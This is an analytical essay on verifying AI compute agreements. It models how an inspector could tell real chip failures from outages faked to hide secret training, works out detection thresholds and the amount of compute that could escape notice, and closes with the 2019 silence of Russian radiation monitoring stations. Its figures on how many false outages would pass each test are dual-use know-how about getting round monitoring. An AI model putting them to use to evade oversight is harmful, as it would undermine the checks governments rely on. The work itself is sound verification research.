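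Collecting more data makes this problem worse. Over 30 days, the standard deviation of the average daily count falls to about 1, so a baseline that is wrong by three outages a day produces a three-sigma discrepancy. A small error in the baseline can therefore make an inspector very confident in a wrong conclusion.

### Bad spells and shared faults

Real failure rates vary over time. RSC-1's ranged from 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers a day. In *Availability in Globally Distributed Storage Systems*, Ford, Labelle and colleagues found similar variation in Google's storage servers, where the daily number of failures shifted as tools, workloads and procedures changed.

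The usual remedy is the negative binomial distribution. It treats each day's count as Poisson but lets the underlying rate vary at random from day to day, which increases the variance (the square of the standard deviation):

variance = μ + μ² / r

The smaller r is, the less steady the rate. The rate typically strays from its average by 32% when r = 10 and by 58% when r = 3. An r of 3 roughly matches RSC-1, where the average rate is 6.5 and 58% of that is 3.8.

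| Model | Standard deviation | False alarms a year at 45 outages | Threshold for about one false alarm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 5.4 | 1 | 45 |
| Negative binomial, r = 10 | 10.6 | 29 | 66 |
| Negative binomial, r = 3 | 17.4 | 61 | 99 |

The higher thresholds avoid most false accusations but miss much more evasion. With r = 10 and the alarm at 66, ten extra outages a day would trigger it on about 2% of days, compared with 18% under the Poisson model.

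The negative binomial model is still too simple because it draws a new rate each day, whereas a driver bug can last for weeks. *Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (2024), a report on training language models on several providers' clusters, describes stable phases and "chaotic" ones, which could start when new servers were added and last a few days or weeks. False alarms at the example site would therefore tend to come in runs, which an inspector could easily mistake for deliberate evasion.

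Faults that silence several devices at once also increase the variance. If the inspector counted silent chips instead of silent servers, the expected number would be 230 a day. The standard deviation would be 15 if chips failed independently, but it is 43 because they go silent in groups of eight. An inspector who assumed independence would set a three-sigma threshold of 276 chips, which 35 broken servers would exceed. At least that many would break on 14% of days, or about 52 times a year.

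The same mistake is possible with switches and power supplies. If a power cut stops 1,000 servers from reporting, the inspector should take them out of the daily count and investigate the power cut as one event. Smaller groups are harder to recognise. Ford and colleagues put failures in the same "burst" if each came within two minutes of the next. They found that 37% of failures belonged to a burst of at least two servers, compared with the roughly 8% expected by chance if failures were unrelated.

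This method wouldn't work with hourly attestations, because they can't time an outage to within two minutes. Outages at the example site are 50 minutes apart on average, so about 8% of unrelated outages would fall within two minutes of another by chance. Widening the window to an hour would raise that to 91%. The inspector would need more precise times from network logs, or much more frequent attestations. If every chip attested every two minutes, the inspector would receive about 830 attestations a second.

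### Small increases that last

A daily threshold ignores the days before. An operator who silenced six extra servers a day would rarely cause a count of 45, but after a week or two the excess would be obvious to anyone who added it up. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, does this with a running total:

S today = max(0, S yesterday + today's count − k)

The allowance k lies about halfway between the normal average and the higher average the inspector wants to detect. On an ordinary day the count is below k and the total falls, but it can't go below zero, so the operator can't use a quiet month to offset high counts later. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit, h.

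For the example site, take k = 32 and h = 20. Here is an invented run in which the operator has been silencing about six extra servers a day:

| Day | Outages | Outages minus 32 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 30 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 38 | +6 | 6 |
| 4 | 36 | +4 | 10 |
| 5 | 34 | +2 | 12 |
| 6 | 41 | +9 | 21 |

The alarm goes off on the sixth day, although no single day came close to 45. On average, the two tests would take this long to detect a steady increase (the CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation):

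| Extra outages a day | Daily threshold of 45 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 11 months | about a year |
| 3 | 65 days | 26 days |
| 6 | 19 days | 8 days |
| 10 | 6 days | 4 days |

The CUSUM is better at finding small increases for about the same number of false alarms, but it is also more sensitive to a wrong baseline. An honest site that had three more outages a day than the inspector expected would set off the alarm every 26 days, and so would a batch of unreliable new servers that caused the same increase. An alarm shows that the rate has probably risen, but not why, so the natural response is to ask the operator what changed.

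### A hundred sites at once

One false alarm a year is tolerable at one site. If the inspector ran the same daily test at 100 sites like this one, there would be about 110 false alarms a year and a 26% chance of at least one on any given day.

To get back to one false alarm a year across all the sites, the inspector would have to raise the threshold from 45 to 54. An operator who silenced ten extra servers a day would then go undetected for 85 days on average, instead of six. The inspector might do better to keep the lower threshold, treat each alarm as a reason to look at the site's records, and require further evidence before making any accusation.

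Sites also don't fail independently. If one driver update raised the count at 30 sites in the same week, all 30 alarms would have the same innocent cause. Comparing sites that installed the update with sites that didn't would help reveal that cause.

The same arithmetic applies when an inspector runs many tests on one site. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A government could fairly object if the inspector searched the records until something looked odd. Agreeing on the tests beforehand would avoid this objection.

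### What patterns can add to the count

Two sites with the same number of outages can differ in how long the outages last, where they occur, which servers they affect and when they begin. Nobody appears to have tested these patterns on attestations from AI chips. *Destination Unreachable* (Bischof, Pitcher and colleagues, 2023) comes closest, comparing 182 government-ordered internet shutdowns with 729 accidental outages on a national scale. The evidence on shared racks and repeat failures comes from ordinary faults, so it can show what is normal but not what evasion looks like.

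The shutdowns lasted a median of 5.5 hours, and the accidental outages 2 hours. The exact lengths differed more. 45% of the shutdowns lasted precisely 4.5, 5.5, 8 or 10 hours, compared with less than 1% of the accidental outages, which gives a likelihood ratio of more than 45. But Myanmar, Syria and Iraq accounted for 143 of the 182 shutdowns, so this ratio partly reflects the habits of three governments. Those governments also had little reason to disguise the timing, while an operator trying to hide work would have a reason to.

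For AI servers, the length of a gap is probably more useful as a check on the operator's explanation. In their simulation, Arfeen and colleagues allowed days for hardware repairs but only three hours for software failures. The three-hour figure is an assumption, not a measurement, but if an operator blamed a four-day gap on a software crash, it would be worth asking why it lasted so long.

The length of outages also matters because an operator could extend real outages without adding to the daily count. If every repair at the example site took seven days instead of five, the site would still have 29 new outages a day, but the average number of silent servers would rise from 144 to 201. The inspector should track the number of silent servers too, since it normally varies by chance with a standard deviation of only 12.

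**Shared rack or switch.** Ford and colleagues score a burst by counting the pairs of failed servers that share a rack:

score = sum over racks of n(n − 1) / 2, where n is the number of failed servers in the rack

If four of five failed servers are in one rack, they form six pairs that share a rack, so the score is 6. If two are in one rack and the other three are each in different racks, the score is 1. The same score can be calculated for any group of servers with something in common. For example, Kokolis and colleagues describe "pods" of 20 servers on the same part of the network in Meta's research clusters. If the example site had the same layout and 12 servers went silent together at random, the expected number of pairs in the same pod would be 0.1. If all 12 were in one pod, there would be 66 pairs.

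Such a high score is very strong evidence of a shared cause, but that cause could be someone deliberately switching off the pod's network. Servers secretly training a model together would also need fast connections to one another, so they might well be neighbours. A large group of widely scattered servers going silent at once may be more informative, because it would be unusual. Among Google's bursts of at least ten servers, only 3% had every server in a different rack. However, a software update can also silence scattered servers at once.

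The inspector would need both a floor plan and a wiring diagram to calculate these scores. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025), a study of GPU failures on the Titan supercomputer, models physical position and network connections separately because physical distance alone can't explain all the correlation between failures.

It is fairly normal for a server to return from repair and go silent again the next day. *Reading between the lines of failure logs* (El-Sayed and Schroeder, 2013) covers nine years of failures in ten clusters at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the seven clusters with smaller servers, a server had a 0.31% chance of failing on a given day, but a 7.2% chance in the day after a previous failure. A failure elsewhere in the same rack raised the chance to 1.2%. Some servers also failed much more often than others, including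 one that failed at more than 30 times the average rate for its cluster.

If a recent outage made another one 20 times as likely at the example site too, about 480 servers a year would go silent again within a day of returning. Under the Poisson model, the figure would be 24. An inspector relying on that model would suspect evasion in hundreds of servers that were merely unreliable.

A hardware test can help to tell faults from evasion. Kokolis and colleagues identified "lemon" servers from signs such as repair tickets, error codes and how often staff had taken a server out of service. More than 85% of these servers then failed a hardware test. A server that repeatedly goes silent but passes every test is therefore more suspicious, provided the inspector supervises the testing. However, up to 15% of genuine lemons would also pass.

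Bischof and colleagues found that 87% of internet shutdowns began on the hour or half hour, compared with 40% of accidental outages. Two-thirds of shutdowns came exactly one, two, three or four days after the previous one in the same country, and almost no accidental outages did. An inspector with hourly attestations couldn't check the starting minute, because they show only that a server went silent sometime between two reports.

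Round numbers suggest that someone planned an outage, but the reason may be innocent. APNIC's *When the Internet goes down* (2018) reports that disruptions in internet providers' networks were more common just after midnight on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays, when major providers carry out maintenance. The weekly pattern disappeared between Christmas and New Year. The inspector should check the timing against any maintenance the operator announced beforehand.

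Whether an outage coincided with an outside event, such as an election, was better evidence of intent. On an ordinary day, a given country had a 0.1% chance of a deliberate shutdown and a 0.2% chance of an accidental outage. On election days, the chances were 1.6% and 0.3%. A lost connection was therefore half as likely to be a shutdown as an accident on an ordinary day, but about five times as likely on an election day. For AI chips, the equivalent might be a group of outages just before an inspection or during a rival's model launch. This is plausible, but no one has the data to test it.

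A country's politics were less helpful for telling accidental outages from deliberate ones. Countries with accidental outages also tended to be poorer and more authoritarian than countries with neither kind, perhaps because they had invested less in infrastructure. An inspector who assumed that a distrusted government's outages were deliberate could mistake accidents for evasion.

**Backfilling.** If only the network fails, a server can store its signed records and send them when the connection returns. A server without power can't produce any. The inspector could question an operator who blames a cut cable but has no stored records, or who blames a power failure but later supplies records from the hours when the server was supposedly off. This test is only plausible so far. It would require servers to store records automatically, since otherwise missing records wouldn't be evidence of anything.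 And because the inspector can't send new nonces over a broken connection, the security chip's clock and counters would have to show when it signed the records.

Before applying any of these tests, the inspector should rule out a fault in its own equipment. Bischof and colleagues do this by checking unrelated parts of the world. If the signal drops there too, they attribute the drop to their measuring system and don't record an outage. The inspector could check attestations from unrelated sites in the same way.

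### A model built for floodgates

For a single gap, the inspector needs a way to combine several weak signs. Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2019), in *Combining Bayesian Networks and Fishbone Diagrams*, worked on a similar problem at a Dutch floodgate, where a sensor measures the water level and the operator has to close the gate if the water gets too high. If the sensor gives wrong readings, the operator needs to know whether it has broken or someone has attacked it, because replacing it won't stop an attacker. Chockalingam and colleagues note that staff often mistake attacks for technical failures at first, possibly because failures are so much more common.

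Their model is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables affect the probabilities of others. It has three layers:

- The top layer contains *contributory factors*, which were present before the problem, such as easy physical access to the sensor or poor maintenance.
- The middle layer is the *cause* of the wrong readings. In the original design, this could be an attack, a technical failure or "others", such as an employee putting the sensor in the wrong place.
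- The bottom layer contains *test results*, such as whether the sensor works again after cleaning.

The user enters whatever is known about the top and bottom layers, and the network calculates the probability of each cause.

The researchers had no usable data on attacks, so they got their numbers from experts. Dutch water experts said there had been few or no attacks, and the operators couldn't share the details or their failure reports. Fourteen people suggested the factors and tests in a workshop and a questionnaire. Ten then individually estimated the probabilities on a scale that matched numbers with verbal descriptions. The researchers averaged the answers, weighting each expert equally.

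With eight contributory factors, each present or absent, there are 256 combinations, far too many for anyone to estimate separately. The researchers reduced this to nine estimates by assuming that the factors act independently. They also dropped the "others" category, because the method allows only two causes. The probability of an attack is then:

P(attack) = [1 − (1 − v₀)(1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…] × (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

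Each v from v₁ onwards is the strength of a factor that suggests an attack, each d is the strength of a factor that suggests a failure, and v₀ covers anything the model leaves out. The formula includes only factors that are present. In an invented case with v₀ = 0.05, v₁ = 0.3, v₂ = 0.2 and d₁ = 0.5, the probability of an attack is 0.468 × 0.5, or about 23%.

The validation was limited. Five water-sector experts reviewed the diagram and wanted no changes. The researchers ran two invented scenarios, one meant to be a failure and the other an attack, and the model's diagnosis was correct in both. They had no real floodgate or test facility, so the model's accuracy in practice is unknown. They warn that the probabilities apply only to one type of floodgate in one setting.

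### A three-variable version for a silent chip

A minimal version for an AI chip would have one variable in each layer: whether the server logged hardware warnings before the gap, whether the gap was deliberate, and whether a supervised test afterwards found a fault. Suppose 0.05% of gaps with earlier warnings and 0.5% of gaps without them are deliberate. Suppose also that the test finds no fault after 90% of deliberate gaps and 15% of innocent ones. The 15% is borrowed from Meta's lemon servers, and the other numbers are invented.

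| Warnings before the gap | Fault found afterwards | Probability that the gap was deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.006% |
| No | Yes | 0.06% |
| Yes | No | 0.3% |
| No | No | 2.9% |

Gaps in the last row are about 500 times as likely to be deliberate as those in the first, so the model would help decide which gaps to investigate. It would not justify an accusation, because even in the last row 97% of gaps are not deliberate. If 5% of gaps without warnings were deliberate, instead of 0.5%, the probability that a gap in the last row was deliberate would be 24%.

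Operators' repair records could supply realistic numbers for innocent gaps. The inspector could collect numbers for deliberate gaps by arranging an exercise at a test cluster, in which one team silences servers on purpose and another tries to tell them apart from real failures. The floodgate researchers suggested such exercises as a source of data on attacks. An exercise would give better evidence than expert guesses, although a team playing the evader for a few weeks may not behave like a government with a year to prepare.

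## How much computing could hide among real failures

An inspector may never learn why a particular server went silent, but can still work out how much computing all the silent servers could have done. If that total is much less than a forbidden project would need, the inspector can tolerate many unexplained gaps.

### If every outage were false

With 2.3 outages per 1,000 servers a day, each lasting five days, the example site has an average of 144 silent servers, or 1,150 chips. That is 1.15% of the site. Assume that a hidden chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the H100's advertised peak for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If every claimed outage were false and all 1,150 chips worked in secret throughout the year, they would do:

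1,150 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 31.5 million seconds = 1.45 × 10²⁵ operations

These are floating-point operations (FLOP), the usual unit for the size of a training run. Epoch AI counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, to match how chip makers usually report speed, so the figure is comparable with published estimates for real models.

This extreme case assumes that nothing at the site ever really breaks, which is absurd, but it still gives a useful ceiling. The inspector calculates the ceiling by adding up the missing chip-hours, about 27,600 a day here, so a wrong estimate of the true failure rate can't distort it. The ceiling covers only registered chips during the hours when their attestations are missing. It leaves out chips that the operator never declared and chips that attest on time while running something forbidden.

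### False outages among real ones

A more realistic evader has real failures too and adds some false ones. In a 30-day month the inspector expects 862.5 outages at the example site, with a standard deviation of 29.4 if they follow a Poisson distribution. An operator could therefore add 88 false outages and remain at about three standard deviations. Each one frees eight chips for five days:

8 × 5 × 86,400 seconds × (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.4 × 10²¹ operations

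A year of this would yield about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the extreme case. That equals the output of 117 chips running all year.

The operator couldn't keep this up unnoticed, though, because the excess grows in proportion to time, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of time. After twelve months there would be 1,057 outages beyond the expected 10,350. The yearly count has a standard deviation of 102, so the total would be more than ten standard deviations too high. The cumulative-sum test would typically raise an alarm within the first month. An inspector who also checked the yearly total, again allowing three standard deviations, would leave room for only about 305 false outages, enough to hide 4 × 10²³ operations.

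That precision requires a more accurate baseline than anyone is likely to have. The 88 false outages are 10% of the monthly total and the 305 are 3% of the yearly total, so a baseline that was too high by the same amount would hide them completely.

Suppose the example site's monthly failure rate varied around its average by 58%, roughly as it did in Meta's RSC-1 cluster. The standard deviation would be about 500 outages a month, so a margin of three standard deviations would allow 1,500 false outages a month, nearly twice the number of real ones. Those false outages would hide 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations a year, more than in the "extreme" case. A test of the monthly count would then be nearly worthless, and the inspector would have to rely on the missing chip-hours instead.

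### Longer repairs, more spares, more sites

The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column keeps the steady failure rate, so it is optimistic.

| Example site, changed as follows | Chips silent or switched off | All of them secretly working (10²⁴ operations a year) | Excess of three standard deviations a month (10²⁴ operations a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,150 | 15 | 1.5 |
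| Repairs take 3 days | 690 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Repairs take 30 days | 6,900 | 87 | 9 |
| 80 outages a day | 3,200 | 40 | 2.4 |
| Another 5,000 chips as spares, switched off | 6,150 | 78 | 1.5, plus 63 from the spares |
| Each outage silences 72 chips | 10,350 | 131 | 13 |
| Ten such sites | 11,500 | 145 | 15 |

Both columns grow in proportion to repair time, so a month's wait for parts multiplies each figure by six. A higher outage rate has less effect on the last column. At 80 outages a day, the extreme case nearly triples, but the excess that could pass as chance rises by only two-thirds.

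The spares matter more than any plausible number of false outages at a single site. If the agreement lets them stay switched off, they send no attestations and never appear in the outage count, so no test of that count can reveal their use. A site could plausibly declare 5% as spares, which was the Delta study's revised estimate for a job with slow recovery. Arfeen and colleagues calculate that a job on 32,000 GPUs linked in groups of 64 would need 7.6% more GPUs as spares, because one broken GPU can make its whole group unusable for that job. But the example site has eight-chip servers, and about 180 spare servers would cover its average of 144 broken servers plus three standard deviations. Those 180 are 1.4% of the site, so if it declared 5%, the inspector could reasonably ask what the rest were for.

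The row with 72 chips per outage represents systems like Nvidia's GB200, which staff may have to repair a rack at a time. It ignores the few cases in which a rack has two faults at once. Most chips in such a rack would be healthy. Under Arfeen and colleagues' design, healthy GPUs that can't work on the main job because a neighbour has failed can run lower-priority work during the repair. The inspector could therefore require healthy chips to keep attesting whenever the rack has power, which would bring the number of silent chips back down.

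For ten sites, the last column assumes that the inspector tests each one separately. Random variation partly cancels out across sites, so testing their combined count would cut the figure from 15 to about 4.6. The gain shrinks if the sites share a driver bug or a shortage of parts. With ten sites that each have 80 outages a day and 5,000 spares, the extreme case reaches 82,000 chips and 10²⁷ operations a year.

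All of these results also scale with chip speed. Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that 8-bit arithmetic has usually been twice as fast as 16-bit, and is 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's Rubin chips. An inspector should therefore state the allowance in chip-hours for each chip model and convert it to operations afterwards.

### Thresholds and frontier models

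Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, explains that under the EU's AI Act, general-purpose models trained with 10²⁵ operations have the potential for "systemic risk". Their developers must assess risks and report serious incidents. The figure associated with SB 53, a Californian law, is 10²⁶. Passing either threshold brings obligations but is not itself a violation, so for an agreement that limits training, the thresholds are only points of comparison.

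Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4o took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, though the estimate is imprecise. The largest training run it lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The table shows how long the example site would need to reach each figure in secret.

| Yardstick | Operations | Every outage false | Three-standard-deviation excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 8 months | 7 years |
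| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 years | 26 years |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 7 years | 68 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 34 years | 340 years |

Most of these times, such as 68 years, are too long for a real project. Epoch AI reports that training runs longer than about nine months are economically suboptimal. In nine months, the extreme case yields 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU threshold. Nine months isn't a hard limit, because an evader with no other chips might accept an inefficient run.

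Grok 4 may be the wrong comparison for a 2026 model. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, some considerably less, and that these included models that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers. Companies usually keep their training figures secret, so outsiders can't say how typical Anthropic is.

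backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the theory that inspectors could monitor every cluster big enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, this theory fails sooner. Nesov replies that it depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities need. "Most" Claude models could leave out the strongest ones, and Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If methods that became available later in 2026 are three times as efficient, a model of the same level would now need 10²⁶. All of these inputs are guesses.

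On those guesses, the example site alone poses little danger, because it would need seven years to match Fable 5.0 even if every outage were false. Ten such sites could do it in about eight months, but only if none of their million chips ever really broke. If false outages added only a three-standard-deviation excess at each site, the ten sites would need almost seven years.

Better algorithms would shorten these times. If efficiency tripled every year, then in less than two years a task that takes 10²⁶ operations now would need no more computing than the example site's extreme case provides in a year. In less than four years, it would need no more than the site's three-standard-deviation excess provides in a year. McCandlish expects algorithms to improve faster as AI does more of the research. An allowance for unexplained gaps that was harmless when an agreement began could therefore become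 dangerous even if the hardware stayed the same. The evader might still fall behind the leading companies, since Epoch AI finds that the computing used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. That would reassure a government worried about losing a race, but it would be less reassuring if the agreement was meant to keep everyone below a certain level of capability.

The yardsticks also assume that the evader trains a model from scratch. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that reinforcement learning is a second stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, among other things. An operator who already had a model from the first stage could spend all of the hidden computing on the second. The agreement would need to specify whether its limit covers further training of existing models, because 1.5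 × 10²⁴ operations looks negligible beside the computing used to train Grok 4 but could be a substantial addition to an existing model's training.

### What scattered servers are good for

The calculation so far treats every hidden chip-hour as equally useful. Real outages are mostly scattered around a site and vary in length, and fake ones would have to look similar to avoid attention. The evader would have at most 144 servers, spread across many racks, and would have to keep switching to others as the supposed repairs ended.

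This arrangement works poorly for ordinary synchronous training, whose chips exchange data at every step. It is much less of a problem for work that fits on one server, such as running a finished model, producing training data with it, or trying out many small experiments. Parts of reinforcement learning also suit separate servers, because a model can attempt many problems independently before a central job trains on the results.

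An inspector who discounted the hidden total for this reason, perhaps by half, would be guessing, because nobody has measured the right discount, and it could disappear as training methods improve. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that developers will be able to spread training over several data centres with little loss of efficiency. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, so that the paper's proposals would still work if it came true. Scattered servers in one building should be easier to combine than separate data centres, so a cautious inspector would apply no discount for training, and certainly none for running finished models.

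### Power and network meters

A chip that stops attesting still needs electricity if it is working. Epoch AI lists the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle as having about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity for the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. At that ratio, the example site would have about 157 megawatts of capacity. The 1,150 chips in the extreme case would use 1.8 megawatts of it, and the 117 chips in the three-standard-deviation case would use less than 0.2 megawatts.

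One meter for the whole site would therefore help little, because an ordinary change in workload could easily shift consumption by more than 1% and hide both cases. Meters on individual servers would be far more informative. Eight busy chips would account for about 13 kilowatts on the same ratio, while a server with a dead power supply should use almost nothing. A frozen server would use an amount somewhere in between. One undergoing diagnostics may briefly use full power, but the meter readings would still put an upper limit on how long its chips could have been busy.

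Baker and colleagues propose power meters for a larger task they call compute accounting, in which inspectors would check that an operator's declared work adds up to the total the meters imply. Engineers could fit the meters to existing chips, but somebody still has to design and make suitable ones, and predicting how much power an AI workload should use remains an open research problem. Silent servers are easier to check because the inspector only needs to tell whether a machine is busy or off, not identify its workload.

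Network taps intercept the data passing between chips. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the taps and use them to look for discrepancies with declared work. When attestations are missing, the obvious discrepancy is heavy traffic to or from a server that is supposed to be broken. Taps would be good at exposing a large training job on servers that aren't sending attestations, because its chips must communicate constantly. They would be weaker against work that stays inside one server, which is also the work that scattered servers do best, so an inspector would want the power meters as well.

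Neither kind of meter helps if someone takes a chip out of a broken server and runs it elsewhere. To catch that, the inspector has to keep track of the chips themselves.

### Sealing, counting and surrendering chips

The simplest control is to put a tamper-evident seal on a broken server while it waits for parts. If staff sealed every silent server within a day, and the seals were reliable, each outage would leave at most one day for hidden work instead of an average of five. The extreme case would fall from 1,150 chips to 230, and from 1.45 × 10²⁵ operations a year to 2.9 × 10²⁴. Technicians would have to break the seal to make the repair, so the real reduction would depend on how much of the five days is spent waiting.

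Spares need similar treatment, but sealing all of them would defeat their purpose, because a large job needs a replacement within minutes. The operator could keep a small number ready and seal the rest. If outages were independent, the example site would rarely have more than 45 in a day, so 45 ready servers, replenished daily, would nearly always be enough. The other 580 of the 625 spare servers in the 5% case could stay sealed. The ready servers should attest like any other. A bad driver could use them up in hours, so the rules would need to let the operator open more at short notice and explain afterwards.

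An operator could also build up hidden computing more slowly, using chips that never come back online. If the example site replaced GPUs at the rate the Delta supercomputer's staff replaced A100s, it would discard about 360 a year. If those GPUs secretly worked and the operator kept them, it would have nearly 1,100 after three years, almost as many as are silent at any one time. They would no longer count as outages, because the operator would have declared them dead and installed replacements.

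The inspector can deal with this by keeping a running balance:

chips delivered = chips attesting + chips silent + chips in store + chips surrendered + chips missing

Suppose the site has received 105,360 chips, including a year's replacements. Of these, 98,850 are attesting, 1,150 are silent, 5,000 are sealed spares, and the operator has surrendered 340 dead ones. That leaves 20 missing. If all 20 were secretly working, they could do about 2.5 × 10²³ operations a year, a sixth of what the monthly test of outages would let through. This count requires no estimate of the failure rate, but it depends on the inspector confirming that the silent and spare chips are on site, since a chip listed as "awaiting repair" could be in another building.

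Inspectors also need to verify the identity of surrendered chips, because an operator could declare a working chip dead, keep it, and hand over a broken one from an undeclared stock. A chip that won't start can't sign anything to prove its identity, so the inspector would have to rely on markings and manufacturing records, which are easier to forge than a signature. The operator might also object to handing over hardware that had processed secret work. Destroying the chip in front of both sides would avoid that objection, as long as the inspector could first establish which chip it was.

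## Russia's radiation monitoring stations in August 2019

The example site is invented, but in August 2019 an international inspector, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, had to deal with real monitoring devices that stopped sending data at a suspicious moment. The CTBTO runs a worldwide network for detecting nuclear explosions. Most of its stations pick up vibrations or sound waves, and another 80 are radionuclide stations, which test the air for radioactive particles.

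CTBTO's *Annual Report 2019* (2020) explains how these work. A pump forces air through a filter, a detector measures the gamma rays coming from the used filter, and the station sends the resulting spectrum to Vienna, where analysts can tell which radioactive isotopes it contains. The host country operates the station. In Russia that means the Defence Ministry, according to Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*

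### From the explosion to "entirely voluntary"

On August 8, an explosion near Nyonoksa, a missile test site on the White Sea, killed five employees of Russia's state nuclear company. The Defence Ministry blamed a liquid-fuelled engine and said radiation was normal, but officials in the nearby city of Severodvinsk reported a brief rise. Russia's weather service later put the peak at about 16 times the average, AP reported.

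The accident almost certainly involved a nuclear reactor. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (Hecla and Kemp, 2026) finds strong evidence of an uncontrolled chain reaction while crews were recovering a test missile.

According to Krzyzaniak (2019), Dubna and Kirov, the two monitoring stations nearest the explosion, stopped transmitting on August 10, and three more stopped on August 13. The CTBTO contacted the operators straight away. Its head, Lassina Zerbo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Russian officials had reported "communication & network issues", according to an excerpt in HotAir's *Russian nuclear monitoring stations went silent after missile blast* (2019).

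On August 20, Zerbo announced that two stations, Peleduy and Bilibino, were working again and were sending stored data from the outage. The same day, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that handing over data was "entirely voluntary for any country". He also argued that the accident was none of the organisation's business (Finnegan, 2019, *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*).

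| Station | Location | Stopped | Simulated arrival of the plume | Status on August 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubna | European Russia | August 10 | August 10–11 | Silent |
| Kirov | European Russia | August 10 | August 10–11 | Silent |
| Zalesovo | Altai, Siberia | August 13 | August 13 | Probably silent |
| Peleduy | Yakutia, Siberia | August 13 | No date reported | Back, backfilling |
| Bilibino | Far East | August 13 | Outside the simulated area | Back, backfilling |
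| Ussuriysk | Far East | Never | Away from the plume | Working |
| Kamchatka | Far East | Never | Away from the plume | Working |

News reports disagreed about whether four or five stations had gone silent. On August 19 the CTBTO named four: Dubna, Kirov, Bilibino and Zalesovo. Zerbo announced the next day that Peleduy had resumed sending data, though nobody had mentioned that station before, as The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* pointed out. Peleduy must therefore have stopped too, so the total was five. Webb (2019) supports this total in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, reporting that only two of Russia's seven stations were sending data by August 13 and that two more had resumed by August 20.

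Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* also counts four stations, but it leaves out Bilibino and says that Zalesovo, the Altai station, had come back. Zerbo named Bilibino instead, so Meduza probably confused the two.

### The odds of five separate failures

Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, calculated the odds that the outages were a coincidence. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) summarises his finding that it was "extraordinarily unlikely" for five stations to independently stop transmitting within days of each other, and even less likely for them to do so within days of a nearby radiological accident.

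Pollack's summary has no figures, but a rough calculation of the same kind shows why the odds are so low. It needs the number of stations, the share of time that each is normally out of contact, and the assumption that they fail independently. The CTBTO reports that its communication links were available 98.32% of the time in 2019, so the average link was down for 1.68% of it. If the same was true of each of Russia's seven stations, the chance of finding exactly five down at a given moment would be:

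21 × 0.0168⁵ × 0.9832² = about 1 in 37 million

The 21 is the number of ways to choose five of seven stations. Adding the chances of six or seven barely changes the answer.

The 1.68% is the weakest input. It is a worldwide average for links, and a station can also go silent because its pump, detector or power supply fails. If each Russian station were out of contact 10% of the time, the chance of at least five being down would rise to about 1 in 5,700. Peleduy may have been offline for an ordinary reason, since it received new equipment and the CTBTO revalidated it during 2019. At the original 1.68%, the chance that at least four of the other six were down is about 1 in 860,000. Unrelated breakdowns are a poor explanation in either case.

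William Tobey, a former US nuclear security official, made the same argument to AP without the arithmetic. He said a power cut or other failure can knock out one site, but is a less likely explanation when more than one is out.

### One network, one operator

Russia never claimed that five stations had failed independently, though. "Communication and network issues" could easily mean that one fault affected several stations, and the calculation doesn't apply to common-cause failures.

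Such a fault is technically plausible. According to the CTBTO, stations in some countries send their data to a single national communications node, which forwards it to Vienna. Ten countries ran such independent subnetworks in 2019. If Russia was one of them, a fault at its node could have stopped data arriving from several stations thousands of kilometres apart.

If a fault like this happened once every 20 years and lasted a week, it would be present about one-thousandth of the time. That is roughly 35,000 times as likely as five independent failures at the 1.68% rate. Dalnoki-Veress's result is therefore good evidence that the outages had a common cause, but it could have been either a bad router or an order from Moscow. The Defence Ministry operated all the stations and had conducted the missile test, so a single decision could have stopped them all from reporting.

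Two of the seven stations stopped sending data on August 10, three stopped on August 13, and two never stopped. A single broken node doesn't explain this pattern well, because it would normally cut off all seven at once. An innocent explanation would have to involve two faults, one fault that spread, or something like a faulty update that reached the stations at different times.

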